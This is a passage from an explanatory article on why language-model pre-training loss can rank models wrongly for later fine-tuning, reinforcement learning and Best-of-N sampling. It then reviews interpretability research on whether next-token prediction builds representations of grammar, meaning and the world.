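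Han and colleagues offer two other explanations for the effect of weight decay. Models trained with more weight decay overfitted the pre-training text less, and simple classifiers could identify the mood and topic of a text more accurately from these models' internal representations. The researchers don't claim to have shown that either difference causes the better results.

### Lower loss from more text or a larger model

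Loss predicts the results of later training much better when it falls because the model is larger or trained on more text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then fine-tuned models of four sizes to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained these by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if all its moves in a puzzle were correct.

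They summarise the results in a formula for the share of puzzles that a model solves in one attempt:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_0\big)$$

L is the loss on new human games after pre-training, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the computation used for reinforcement learning. When C equals the reference value C₀, the second term is zero and the loss alone predicts the result. The function g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in C, and it is larger for models pre-trained on more games.

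After reinforcement learning, models with lower pre-training loss tended to score higher on the puzzles. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 with little reinforcement learning and −0.99 with ten thousand times as much. Loss predicted scores less well before reinforcement learning began, so the later training strengthened the connection here, whereas changes in weight decay and learning rate had weakened it.

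Performance is easier to predict from loss in chess, because the pre-training text and the test both consist entirely of moves. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text and tested on mathematics problems. Here too, the training text matched the task, and all 14 checkpoints came from a single training run.

The models in the two groups of studies reached a lower loss in different ways. In Shen's experiments, the models with lower loss were larger or had seen more data, and all the models then had the same kind of post-training. The 14 mathematical checkpoints also went through the same reduction in learning rate, which is what Yano and colleagues varied. Han's and Yano's models saw the same amount of the same text and differed in how closely the training algorithm fitted them to it. A model that has seen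 more text has probably learned something that later training can use, whereas some of the improvement from a closer fit may be specific to the pre-training text.

More text may not help indefinitely, however. Springer and others argued in 2025 that very long pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune, and Yano and colleagues cite this as a reason not to judge base models by their pre-training results. Shen's experiment on mathematics does not fully test the claim because it covered 10 to 200 tokens per parameter, while developers now train some models on thousands per parameter.

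It is also unclear whether these settings matter more or less in larger models. Han and colleagues suspect that for very large models with long training, the benefits of a much lower loss may outweigh those of being easy to fine-tune. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the same value of weight decay was best for both loss and ease of fine-tuning. Yano's results suggest the opposite, since the advantage of a constant learning rate was greater at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Developers can find out for their own models by fine-tuning several candidates before choosing one, which takes far less compute than pre-training them.

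## How an average over words can rank models wrongly

Some of the mismatch between loss and performance comes from averaging loss over words. Even when two models share a tokenizer and are tested on the same text, the one with the lower loss can be the worse choice, because the average doesn't reflect which errors a user would notice or how many attempts the model gets.

### One decisive token among a thousand

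A single token, such as the final figure of a calculation, can determine whether a 1,000-token answer is right. For example, model A might give that token a probability of 0.5 and each of the 999 routine tokens 0.99, while model B gives it 0.01 and each routine token 0.995.

Model A's loss totals 10.04 nats on the routine tokens and 0.69 on the decisive one, an average of 0.0107 per token. Model B's loss totals 5.01 and 4.61, an average of 0.0096. B has the lower average loss, but it gets the decisive token right 1% of the time, compared with 50% for A.

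Which model has the lower average loss depends on the length of the answer. B's loss is 0.005 nats lower than A's on each routine token but 3.9 nats higher on the decisive one, so B needs about 780 routine tokens to have the lower average. In an answer of 100 tokens, A would have the lower loss.

The loss accurately measures how likely a model is to reproduce the whole answer word for word, and B is three times as likely as A to do so. Users rarely need the exact wording, but they do need the final figure to be right.

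The average can also hide how well a model uses a long document. The LongEval benchmark gives a model hundreds of lines, each with a name and a number, and asks for the number on one of them. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, which any model can predict. Only the number requires finding the right line. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested two models on prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Perplexity on the number closely tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

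Ordinary text does not come with its decisive tokens marked. To find them, Fang and colleagues had a separate evaluator model predict every token twice, once from all the earlier text and once from only the last K tokens, and took the difference:

$$\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})-\ln p(w_t \mid w_{t-K},\dots,w_{t-1})$$

In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2, which means that the distant text made them more than seven times as likely. The researchers computed perplexity on only these tokens, leaving out those that the evaluator still predicted very poorly, and called the result LongPPL. Across nine models, its correlation with scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, was −0.96. Ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with those scores. Similarly, *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text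 Understanding?* (2024) had earlier reported that Llama 2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts. Most words in a long text can be predicted from the few pages before them, so a model that can no longer read the beginning predicts them nearly as well.

Giving such tokens extra weight during fine-tuning can help too. When Fang and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B on a collection of books, its accuracy on LongEval after 200 steps was 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was only 1.3 points on LongBench, and only 2 points on LongEval when the training text was research papers.

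LongPPL is not a better loss for every purpose, because which tokens are decisive depends on the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different ways of writing short chains of reasoning. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how well they worked, while two versions of LongPPL had only 0.60 and 0.62. These chains were too short for LongPPL's emphasis on distant context to help.

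Other kinds of data support the more general lesson about averaging. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025), perplexity on individual tokens predicted benchmark results better than averages over passages or documents in 15 of 20 comparisons. For models that generate speech, *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) replaced the overall average with measures that agreed better with listeners' ratings. This changed how the models compared, and the best one was much closer to human speech than the average had suggested.

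Someone choosing between A and B should therefore compare their loss on the tokens that decide whether an answer is right. If those tokens are hard to identify, comparing how many questions in a set each model answers correctly is safer.

### Being right and being sure

The loss can rank models wrongly even when every answer is a single token. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1−γ, which they call its confidence. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, its loss is

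$$L=-a\ln(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\ln\gamma$$

The formula gives these values:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The model in the second row is right more often than the one in the first, but its loss is much higher, and even slightly higher than that of the model in the last row, which guesses. A wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 nats at a confidence of 0.99 but only 1.6 at 0.80, while a right answer has a small loss at either confidence. A model with a confidence of 0.99 would have to be right 89% of the time to match the first model's loss.

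Loss can also rank a model too low because the model is underconfident. The model in the fourth row is the most accurate in the table, but it has a higher loss than the first, whose accuracy is ten percentage points lower. Veličković and colleagues point out that developers can lower an underconfident model's loss just by making it more confident, even if it becomes less accurate.

Whether the ranking is wrong depends on how people use the model. Someone who always takes the model's most probable answer is better off with the second model than with the first. But suppose a clinic accepts a model's answer when its probability is high and sends the other cases to a doctor. If a model gives its wrong answers a probability of 99%, those cases would never reach the doctor, so the penalty in the loss is justified.

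If only accuracy matters, adjusting each model's temperature is a simple partial remedy. Setting the second model's temperature to 2.65 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.85 and leaves its preferred answer unchanged. Its loss is then 0.42, as shown in the third row, which correctly places it ahead of the first model. A developer can choose a temperature for each model on one sample of text and compare their losses on another. Real models are too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others, so a single setting will not correct everything.

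The problem gets worse on unfamiliar inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to say whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between loss and a measure of accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident. The researchers chose this task because transformers are known to struggle with longer strings, so the result shows that such a reversal can happen but doesn't show that it is common. The result is still a reason to distrust small differences in loss when the test text is unlike the training text.

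### A wrong copy with almost no loss

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model's errors can have almost no effect on its average loss. In their task, the model must copy a string of bits exactly. If it can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of some string, there is another string at every large enough length that it copies wrongly, even though its average loss on that string is almost as low as on the first.

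The proof relies on a 2025 result by Pasten and others. In many transformers, two long inputs that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places lead to nearly the same predictions. Flipping one bit of a very long string that the model copies correctly therefore hardly changes the model's predictions, so it writes out the original string and gets that bit wrong. The penalty for that bit is bounded because the software keeps every probability above zero, and the average divides the penalty by the length of the string. If the model gave the correct bit a probability of 0.001, the penalty of 6.9 nats would add 0.069 to the average over 100 bits, but only 0.00007 over 100,000.

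The theorem applies to transformers that read from left to right and encode the position of each token in one of the usual ways. It also assumes that the model always picks its most probable token, although Veličković and colleagues show that a model that samples its tokens at random would usually make the same mistake if it were confident enough. The most demanding assumption is that the model copies every opening stretch of some infinitely long string, which no experiment can confirm. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that fails on all very long strings, even though such a model is worse at copying. It also doesn't establish how long the strings must be or how common the failures are.

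To test this in practice, the researchers asked Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, to copy strings of zeros and strings of zeros ending in a single one. As the strings got longer, its predictions for the two kinds became more alike, as did its average losses, and the probability it gave to the final one collapsed. Both the probabilities and the losses were noisy, because Gemma can output many symbols besides zero and one, and because it is bad at counting and sometimes predicted that the string would end early. The trend fits the theorem, but it comes from one very repetitive kind of string.

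A low average loss is poor evidence that a model is reliable at tasks that a single wrong character can ruin, such as copying an account number from a long document. Counting exact matches is a better way to compare models for such work.

### One attempt or a hundred

So far, each model has had one attempt at each question. If a person or a program can recognise a good answer, a developer can instead draw N answers and keep the best, a method called Best-of-N. This method requires coverage, meaning the model must give good answers enough probability for one to appear among the N drawn.

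Suppose every question has exactly one right answer. An even model gives that answer a probability of 0.05 on every question. A patchy model gives it 0.9 on nine questions out of ten and one in a million on the tenth.

| Model | Average error per answer | Solved in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3.00 nats | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Patchy | 1.48 nats | 81% | 90% | 90% |

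The patchy model has half the average error of the even model and is far better for someone who asks once. But with more than about 45 attempts, the even model solves more questions, because more attempts cannot realistically help the patchy model on the questions it misses.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that captures this difference, the coverage profile:

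$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here x is a question, y a complete answer, π the source of the answers the model should be able to give, and π̂ the model. The coverage profile is the share of the source's answers whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability under the source. A lower coverage profile is better, despite the name. The even model's probabilities are too low by a factor of 20, so its coverage profile is zero with N = 100 and 100% with N = 10. The patchy model's is 10% in both cases.

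If a model gives an answer a probability of one in a thousand, that answer turns up about once in a thousand attempts, so the coverage profile largely determines how well Best-of-N can work. Chen and colleagues show that about 2M ln(1/ε) samples are enough to come within Cov_M + ε of the source's success rate, if Cov_M is at most one half. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 samples. Conversely, for any model and any N, there is a task on which Best-of-N falls short of the source by at least half of Cov_2N.

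This second result concerns the worst possible task. A mathematics problem may have thousands of valid written solutions that end in the same number, and a model can miss most of them and still reach that number. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage profile may therefore understate how well a model will do when only the final answer counts.

The loss depends on the same ratio of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the loss that training can remove, is the average of the ratio's logarithm, while the coverage profile records how often the ratio reaches N. An average limits how often extreme values can occur:

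$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln N-1+1/N}$$

If the divergence for a complete answer is 0.1 nats, the coverage profile at N = 100 is at most 2.8%. But the divergence usually grows with the length of the answer. A model that is only 0.01 nats per token above the floor has a divergence of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound is then 277%, which is uninformative because the coverage profile can't exceed 100% anyway.

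Average accuracy still matters for post-training. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a simplified kind of post-training and relates the base model's average prediction error to how plausible the model's text is and how many options post-training has to choose from.

### When lower loss means worse coverage

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues saw coverage get worse while the divergence kept falling. A small transformer read a list of connections in a network and had to write a path from the start to the goal. Each network had four valid paths, but the training examples showed only one, chosen by a rule about odd and even numbers. The examples followed this rule in 90% of the networks and its opposite in the other 10%. The list of connections contained a sign of which rule applied, but it was too complicated for the model to learn.

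The divergence fell throughout this training. Coverage improved at first and then got worse, as the model concentrated on the more common rule. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for a small number of attempts, but the coverage profile did better for a large number.

A simplified calculation shows why. A model that cannot tell which rule applies has to divide its probability between two paths. An even split gives an average error of 0.69 nats, as with "began" and "expanded" in the sentence about Augustus. A 90–10 split, which matches the data, gives 0.33. With one attempt, the 90–10 split finds the right path 82% of the time and the even split 50%. With five attempts, the 90–10 split succeeds 94.1% of the time and the even split 96.9%. The model with the 90–10 split predicts better because it has learned how common each rule is, but that knowledge is of little use to someone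 who can try both.

Chen and colleagues propose choosing between checkpoints with a tournament instead of by loss. For each checkpoint and each rival, a developer counts the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the network task, the tournament picked checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence. It would also choose the even model over the patchy one with N = 100, but the patchy one with N = 10, so the developer has to decide first how many attempts the model will get.

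Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their trained versions when given enough attempts, but this may depend on model size. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), mostly the larger base models overtook their trained versions, and they were still less likely to succeed on every attempt. Post-training increased the coverage of the smallest models, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, mainly by teaching them basic skills such as writing valid commands to other programs.

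Test scores can mislead someone choosing a model for further training, in the same way that loss can. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuning on short examples can raise scores before reinforcement learning, but often leads to worse results afterwards than fine-tuning on examples of varied length. A safer test would give each candidate model many attempts at a few hundred problems.

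### Why next-token prediction often gives good coverage anyway

Base models usually have enough coverage for post-training to work, even though developers train them only to reduce the loss. Chen and colleagues call this the coverage principle and explain it by the logarithm in the loss. If a model gives an answer in the training text at most 1/100 of its true probability, its loss on that answer is at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, higher than if it had used the true probability. A model that did this to 10% of the answers would add at least 0.46 nats per answer to its average loss. It could hardly make that up on the other answers, because no model is likely to beat the true probabilities by much over a large sample. Training for the best overall fit therefore tends to rule out such a model.

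Their theorem states that, with high probability, the model that fits the training answers best satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\lesssim\frac{F}{\ln N}+G_N$$

up to a constant factor. F reflects how many finely different models training has to choose between, relative to the number of training answers. G_N is a similar term that counts only large differences between models and also allows for rare answers missing from the training data. Both shrink as the data grow, and neither depends explicitly on the length of an answer. The divergence has no such guarantee.

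The contrast is clearest when a model misses a possible answer entirely. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is "yes" and the rest are "no". There is a 61% chance that "yes" never appears in 500 training examples, in which case the model that fits those examples best gives "yes" a probability of zero. The model's divergence from the true source is then infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.1%, because it misses one answer in 1,000.

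In a second experiment with networks, the researchers varied the path length, training models on paths through 8, 16 or 24 layers of nodes. For each length, 5% of the examples followed a rule that was too hard to learn and required a choice at half of the layers. At the end of training, the divergence was larger for longer paths, in proportion to their length, while the coverage profile was about the same for all three. A longer path adds wrong guesses to the same 5% of examples, which increases the total error without increasing the number of answers the model misses.

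The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible fit. Chen and colleagues prove that when a simplified language model is trained on each example once, the most basic training algorithm can give coverage that worsens as answers get longer. Limiting the size of each update removes this problem. They suspect that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, has a similar benefit, but they haven't proved it.

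The theorem also assumes that the true probabilities are among those the network can represent. The model in the first network experiment could not learn which rule applied, so its coverage could get worse as its loss fell. The analysis treats pre-training text as questions paired with answers and assumes that the same kinds of questions come up later. Good coverage is enough for Best-of-N, but nobody knows exactly what reinforcement learning requires.

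Above all, the training data must already contain good answers. The theorem compares the model with the source of its training text, so its guarantee for a task depends on how often that source answers correctly. If 10% of the source's answers are correct, a coverage profile of 0.5% at N/10 is multiplied by 10, so Best-of-N fails on at most about 5% of questions. If only one answer in 1,000 is correct, a coverage profile of the same size is multiplied by 1,000, which puts the bound above 100% and guarantees nothing. The coverage principle gives no reason to expect a correct answer to a problem that nobody has solved in writing, however many samples a developer draws.

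## Whether prediction builds representations of meaning and of the world

Losses and test scores measure only a model's output, and networks that work very differently inside can produce similar output. To find out whether prediction teaches a network what a text is about, researchers also examine the numbers inside it. They have found representations of grammar, concepts and even the situation behind a text, but these are often patchier than you would expect from the model's accuracy.

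### Reading a representation and changing it

At every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which each layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the network converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can check what a vector contains with a probe, a small classifier that they train on labelled examples. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, calculates

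$$P(\text{yes})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here h is the network's vector, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ turns a score into a probability, as it does in InstructGPT's reward model. If the probe gives correct answers for new sentences, the vector contains the information.

Extracting information from a network's activations with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. The information may be a by-product of another calculation, or a complicated probe may have computed it. For example, a probe given a full list of chess moves could learn the rules and compute the position, even if the network had not. Researchers therefore often try the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

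An intervention tests whether the model uses the information encoded in a vector. Researchers change the vector so that it encodes something else, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes to match. OpenAI's experiment with Amazon reviews used both methods on the unit that tracked sentiment.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how the two methods can give different results. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in, such as Spanish. They could read the name of the language from the network's vectors about equally often in four tasks. Then they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model now answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García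 Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. A probe alone would have suggested that the representation mattered equally in all four tasks.

Interventions can mislead too. If editing a vector doesn't change the network's answer, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A large edit can also push the vector into a state that no real text produces. The most convincing result is a small edit that leads to the specific new answer the researchers had predicted.

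### Grammar and perplexity

Researchers can also study a model through its output probabilities alone, by comparing sentences that differ in one respect. A model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues built 34 sets of such tests in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) to find out whether models with lower perplexity have learned more grammar.

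Many of the tests require a model's probabilities to meet several conditions. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" for the main verb. "Found" should be less surprising if "forgotten" replaces "kicked", and also if the sentence begins "The child who was kicked". Adding "who was" should reduce the surprise less when the verb is already "forgotten". A model passes only if it meets all three conditions. Across all the tests, random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

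Hu and colleagues trained five kinds of model on four collections of newspaper text, ranging from 1 to 42 million tokens. One kind, a recurrent neural network grammar, learned from sentences with their grammatical structure marked. On the largest collection, it predicted text worse than an ordinary recurrent network did, with a perplexity of 69.6 compared with 57.1, but it did clearly better on the grammar tests when averaged over the four collections. The kind of model also affected the grammar scores more than the amount of text did.

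The GPT-2 design had the lowest perplexity on the largest collection, 32.1, and a high grammar score. It divided words into pieces that OpenAI had chosen using a much larger body of text. When Hu and colleagues trained versions that read whole words, perplexity remained good but the grammar scores fell sharply, which seems to weaken the evidence for a link between perplexity and grammar.

Later work removed this complication by giving every model the same tokens. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) reports that models trained on the same text had very similar perplexities but differed greatly on the grammar tests. Those trained to produce each sentence's structure along with its words did consistently better. Both measures improved with more training text, so they were linked again across models trained on different amounts of it. *Composition, Attention, or Both?*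 (2022) compared four kinds of model trained on sentences with their structure marked, and the two with better perplexity had worse grammar scores. In both papers, the perplexities of models that use structure are approximate because they were measured with the correct structure supplied.

All these models are tiny by current standards. Even in 2020, the largest GPT-2 that Hu's group tested, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, was close to perfect on five of the test sets. So the results don't show that large models lack grammar, but they do show that two networks can predict about equally well when only one has learned a particular rule, because sentences that depend on the rule contribute little to the average.

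### What accurate prediction guarantees about words

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* proves a result about what a low loss does guarantee. In its last step, a language model compares the vector for the context with a fixed vector for each token on its list, called the token's embedding. The better the match, the more probability the token gets. The theorem relates the distance between two embeddings to the contexts in which the two tokens occur:

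$$\sqrt{1-e^{-b^2D/8}}-\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}\;\le\; d\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-B^2D/8}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$$

The quantity d measures how much the contexts differ, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if the tokens share none. D is the squared distance between the embeddings, ε is the model's average loss above the floor, and p is the frequency of the rarer token. The constants b and B depend on the model.

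If prediction were perfect, tokens that occur in exactly the same contexts would have the same embedding and tokens with different contexts would have different ones, so the network would group words by how people use them. A small network trained only on next-token prediction came close to this in a simulation with 48 artificial tokens in 16 groups of synonyms. Across pairs of groups, the distance between the two groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the difference between their contexts.

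The guarantee is very weak for real vocabularies. If a word makes up one token in 100,000, keeping the error term √(ε/p) below 0.1 requires the model's loss to be within a ten-millionth of a nat of the floor, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty about where the floor lies. Rare words may still have good embeddings in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Words that appear in similar contexts also don't always have similar meanings, since "hot" and "cold" fit into many of the same sentences.

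The loss doesn't determine a unique representation either. Stretching all the word embeddings along one axis and shrinking the context vectors along it by the same factor leaves their dot products, and so every prediction, unchanged, but it changes the distances between words. Treating those distances as a map of meaning therefore relies on something the loss alone doesn't determine.

The same paper helps explain why simple probes often work. After "travelled to", many of the likely next words are place names. If those names have similar embeddings, the context vector has to match all of them, and a linear probe can detect that a place name is likely. This explanation covers only properties that affect which words are likely to come next.

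All of this concerns relations among words, and even those who argue that form cannot teach meaning accept that a learner can pick up such relations from text. It is harder to show that prediction can produce a representation of the situation the words describe.

### A board reconstructed from a list of moves

The best-known evidence that prediction builds such representations comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and others trained in 2022 on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours along several lines, and a single move can change many of those colours. The transcripts listed only the squares that the players chose, and the network was given neither the board nor the rules.

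After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its preferred next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the researchers also trained a network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it still made almost no errors.

A probe could read the state of each square from the network's vectors with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li's group then altered the vectors until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, and compared the moves the network now predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The mismatches averaged 0.12 per test, compared with 2.68 when the vectors were left alone. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach. The network was therefore using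 its representation of the board to predict moves.

Simple linear probes had failed in this study, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that a linear probe succeeds if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.

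Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences can produce a representation of the hidden state that generated them, but not that it must. Random Othello games are also an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the board and the training games cover a wide variety of positions.

### Maps and orbits that do not hold together

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and others found a much less coherent representation of the world in transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. By the usual tests, the models still seemed to have learned the map, because they almost always proposed a legal turn and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

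Vafa's group then applied a stricter test. Two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations, and routes that lead to different intersections should differ in at least one. The model trained on the shortest routes often failed both parts of this test. The street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes included streets that don't exist, some of them running over other streets. Forcing detours exposed the problem in practice. When the researchers imposed an unexpected legal turn about 1% of the time, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

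In 2025, Vafa and others tried a similar idea with simulated solar systems. A transformer learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to predict the force acting on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formulas that best described the model's answers looked nothing like Newton's law, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

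This is good evidence that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task, though its training hardly required it to. Kepler described planets' elliptical orbits and varying speeds decades before Newton explained them. A model can predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to its earlier positions, without calculating any force.

### How both results can be true

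The Othello probes test whether the network encodes the current state, while the test on taxi routes measures whether the model's map is consistent, which a world model also requires. The taxi model did well when probed for its current state, but its map was inconsistent.

Next-token accuracy can hide such a failure because many different situations allow the same next step. Vafa's group illustrates this with Connect Four on a very tall board. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that treats every column as open, whatever moves have been played, will be right for at least the first 1,000 moves. Training on next-token loss pushes a network to distinguish two situations only when the difference affects some token in the training text.

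Training data strongly affects how well a model represents the world. A taxi model trained on random drives recovered a much more accurate map and coped better with detours than one trained on shortest routes, which rarely show what happens after a wrong turn. Similarly, Othello models trained on random games did far better on the stricter tests than those trained on championship games, in which good players avoid most legal moves.

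Making a model larger may not be enough to fix the problem, because mistakes after a rare detour hardly affect the average loss. By this reasoning, a model trained on the web should represent common situations well, since people describe them in many ways. It should be less reliable about situations that hardly anyone writes about. Vafa's experiments make that plausible, but they used small models trained on a single kind of data.

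### Inside large language models

In 2025, Oscar Skean and others compared vectors from different layers of many large language models on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. Vectors from a middle layer nearly always gave better results than those from the last layer. This makes sense if the last layers specialise in choosing the next token and discard information they don't need for it.

Gurnee and colleagues observed that change directly. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a tiny change to the vector there affects the network's final vector h_final at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

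$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

From this they obtained a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, which is the change that on average makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. The method, which they call the Jacobian lens, turns a vector into a short list of words. Researchers can also use it to swap the amounts of two words in the vector without changing the rest of it.

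In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the word represented most strongly in several layers was "orange", which was not what the model was about to write. In the last few layers, the strongest was "edly", the next token.

Interventions showed that some of these representations take part in reasoning. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers contained "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. (A similar replacement changed the word with which a model ended a rhyming line.)

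One possible explanation is that the vector for "ant" already contains a little of "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also replacing the answers. Replacing the animal had its effect about 17% earlier in the network than replacing the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal first. Calculations followed a similar order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49.

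A single representation can also serve several purposes. When the researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength, and it worked worst with number words.

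Language models seem to use some of the same concepts in several languages. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, its middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed its Chinese answer from the word for "big" to the word for "long".

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and was persuaded that models store intermediate results this way. He was less sure about the details. In some of the Qwen prompts, replacing the answer worked about as well as replacing the intermediate concept. He also warned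 that English words might dominate the lists partly because their vectors are longer, and that the vectors for a word and its translation probably overlap.

The experiments also suggest that a model doesn't need such concepts for every prediction. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers while it did so. Changing the representations of numbers didn't affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same change altered the answer from 46 to 65. Much of the model's fluent continuation of text seems to use representations that the lens doesn't show.

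Probes can exaggerate how much of a representation matters. Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary probes for the unspoken concepts in 90 prompts and divided each probe's direction into two parts. The part that the lens could express typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, but replacing it produced the expected new answer 61% of the time. Replacing the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept it from affecting the first part.

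Most of these results come from models that had already been through post-training, so we can't credit them all to next-token prediction. According to Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who read the work before publication, a comparison with a base model showed that it already had this store of flexible concepts. Post-training added the point of view of an assistant. On that evidence, prediction built much of the machinery, and post-training changed what the model used it for.

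### The comparison with the brain

Some researchers have looked for the same representations in people. In a 2023 paper, Charlotte Caucheteux and others analyzed brain scans from 304 people who had listened to short stories. They used GPT-2's vectors for the words in each story to predict the listeners' brain activity. The predictions improved when they added vectors for words the listeners had not yet heard, most of all with words about eight places ahead. Activity in the frontal and parietal lobes matched more distant and more abstract forecasts than activity in regions that process sound. Caucheteux's group concluded that the brain predicts at several levels and time scales, whereas a language model's training concentrates on the next word.

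In 2022, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth objected to treating such matches as evidence that brains and language models share the goal of prediction. They compared many representations from different language systems and found that a representation's usefulness for other language tasks explained its match with the brain about as well as its information about the next word did. Within a single language model, the layers best at predicting upcoming words matched the brain less well than other layers. This fits Skean's finding that the middle layers are the most widely useful.

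Upcoming words can also improve the match with brain activity even if the listener isn't forecasting. A story about a storm will probably still be about the storm eight words later, so the later words help to identify a topic the listener has already understood. Caucheteux's result is compatible with forecasting in the brain, but a shared topic could account for part of it.

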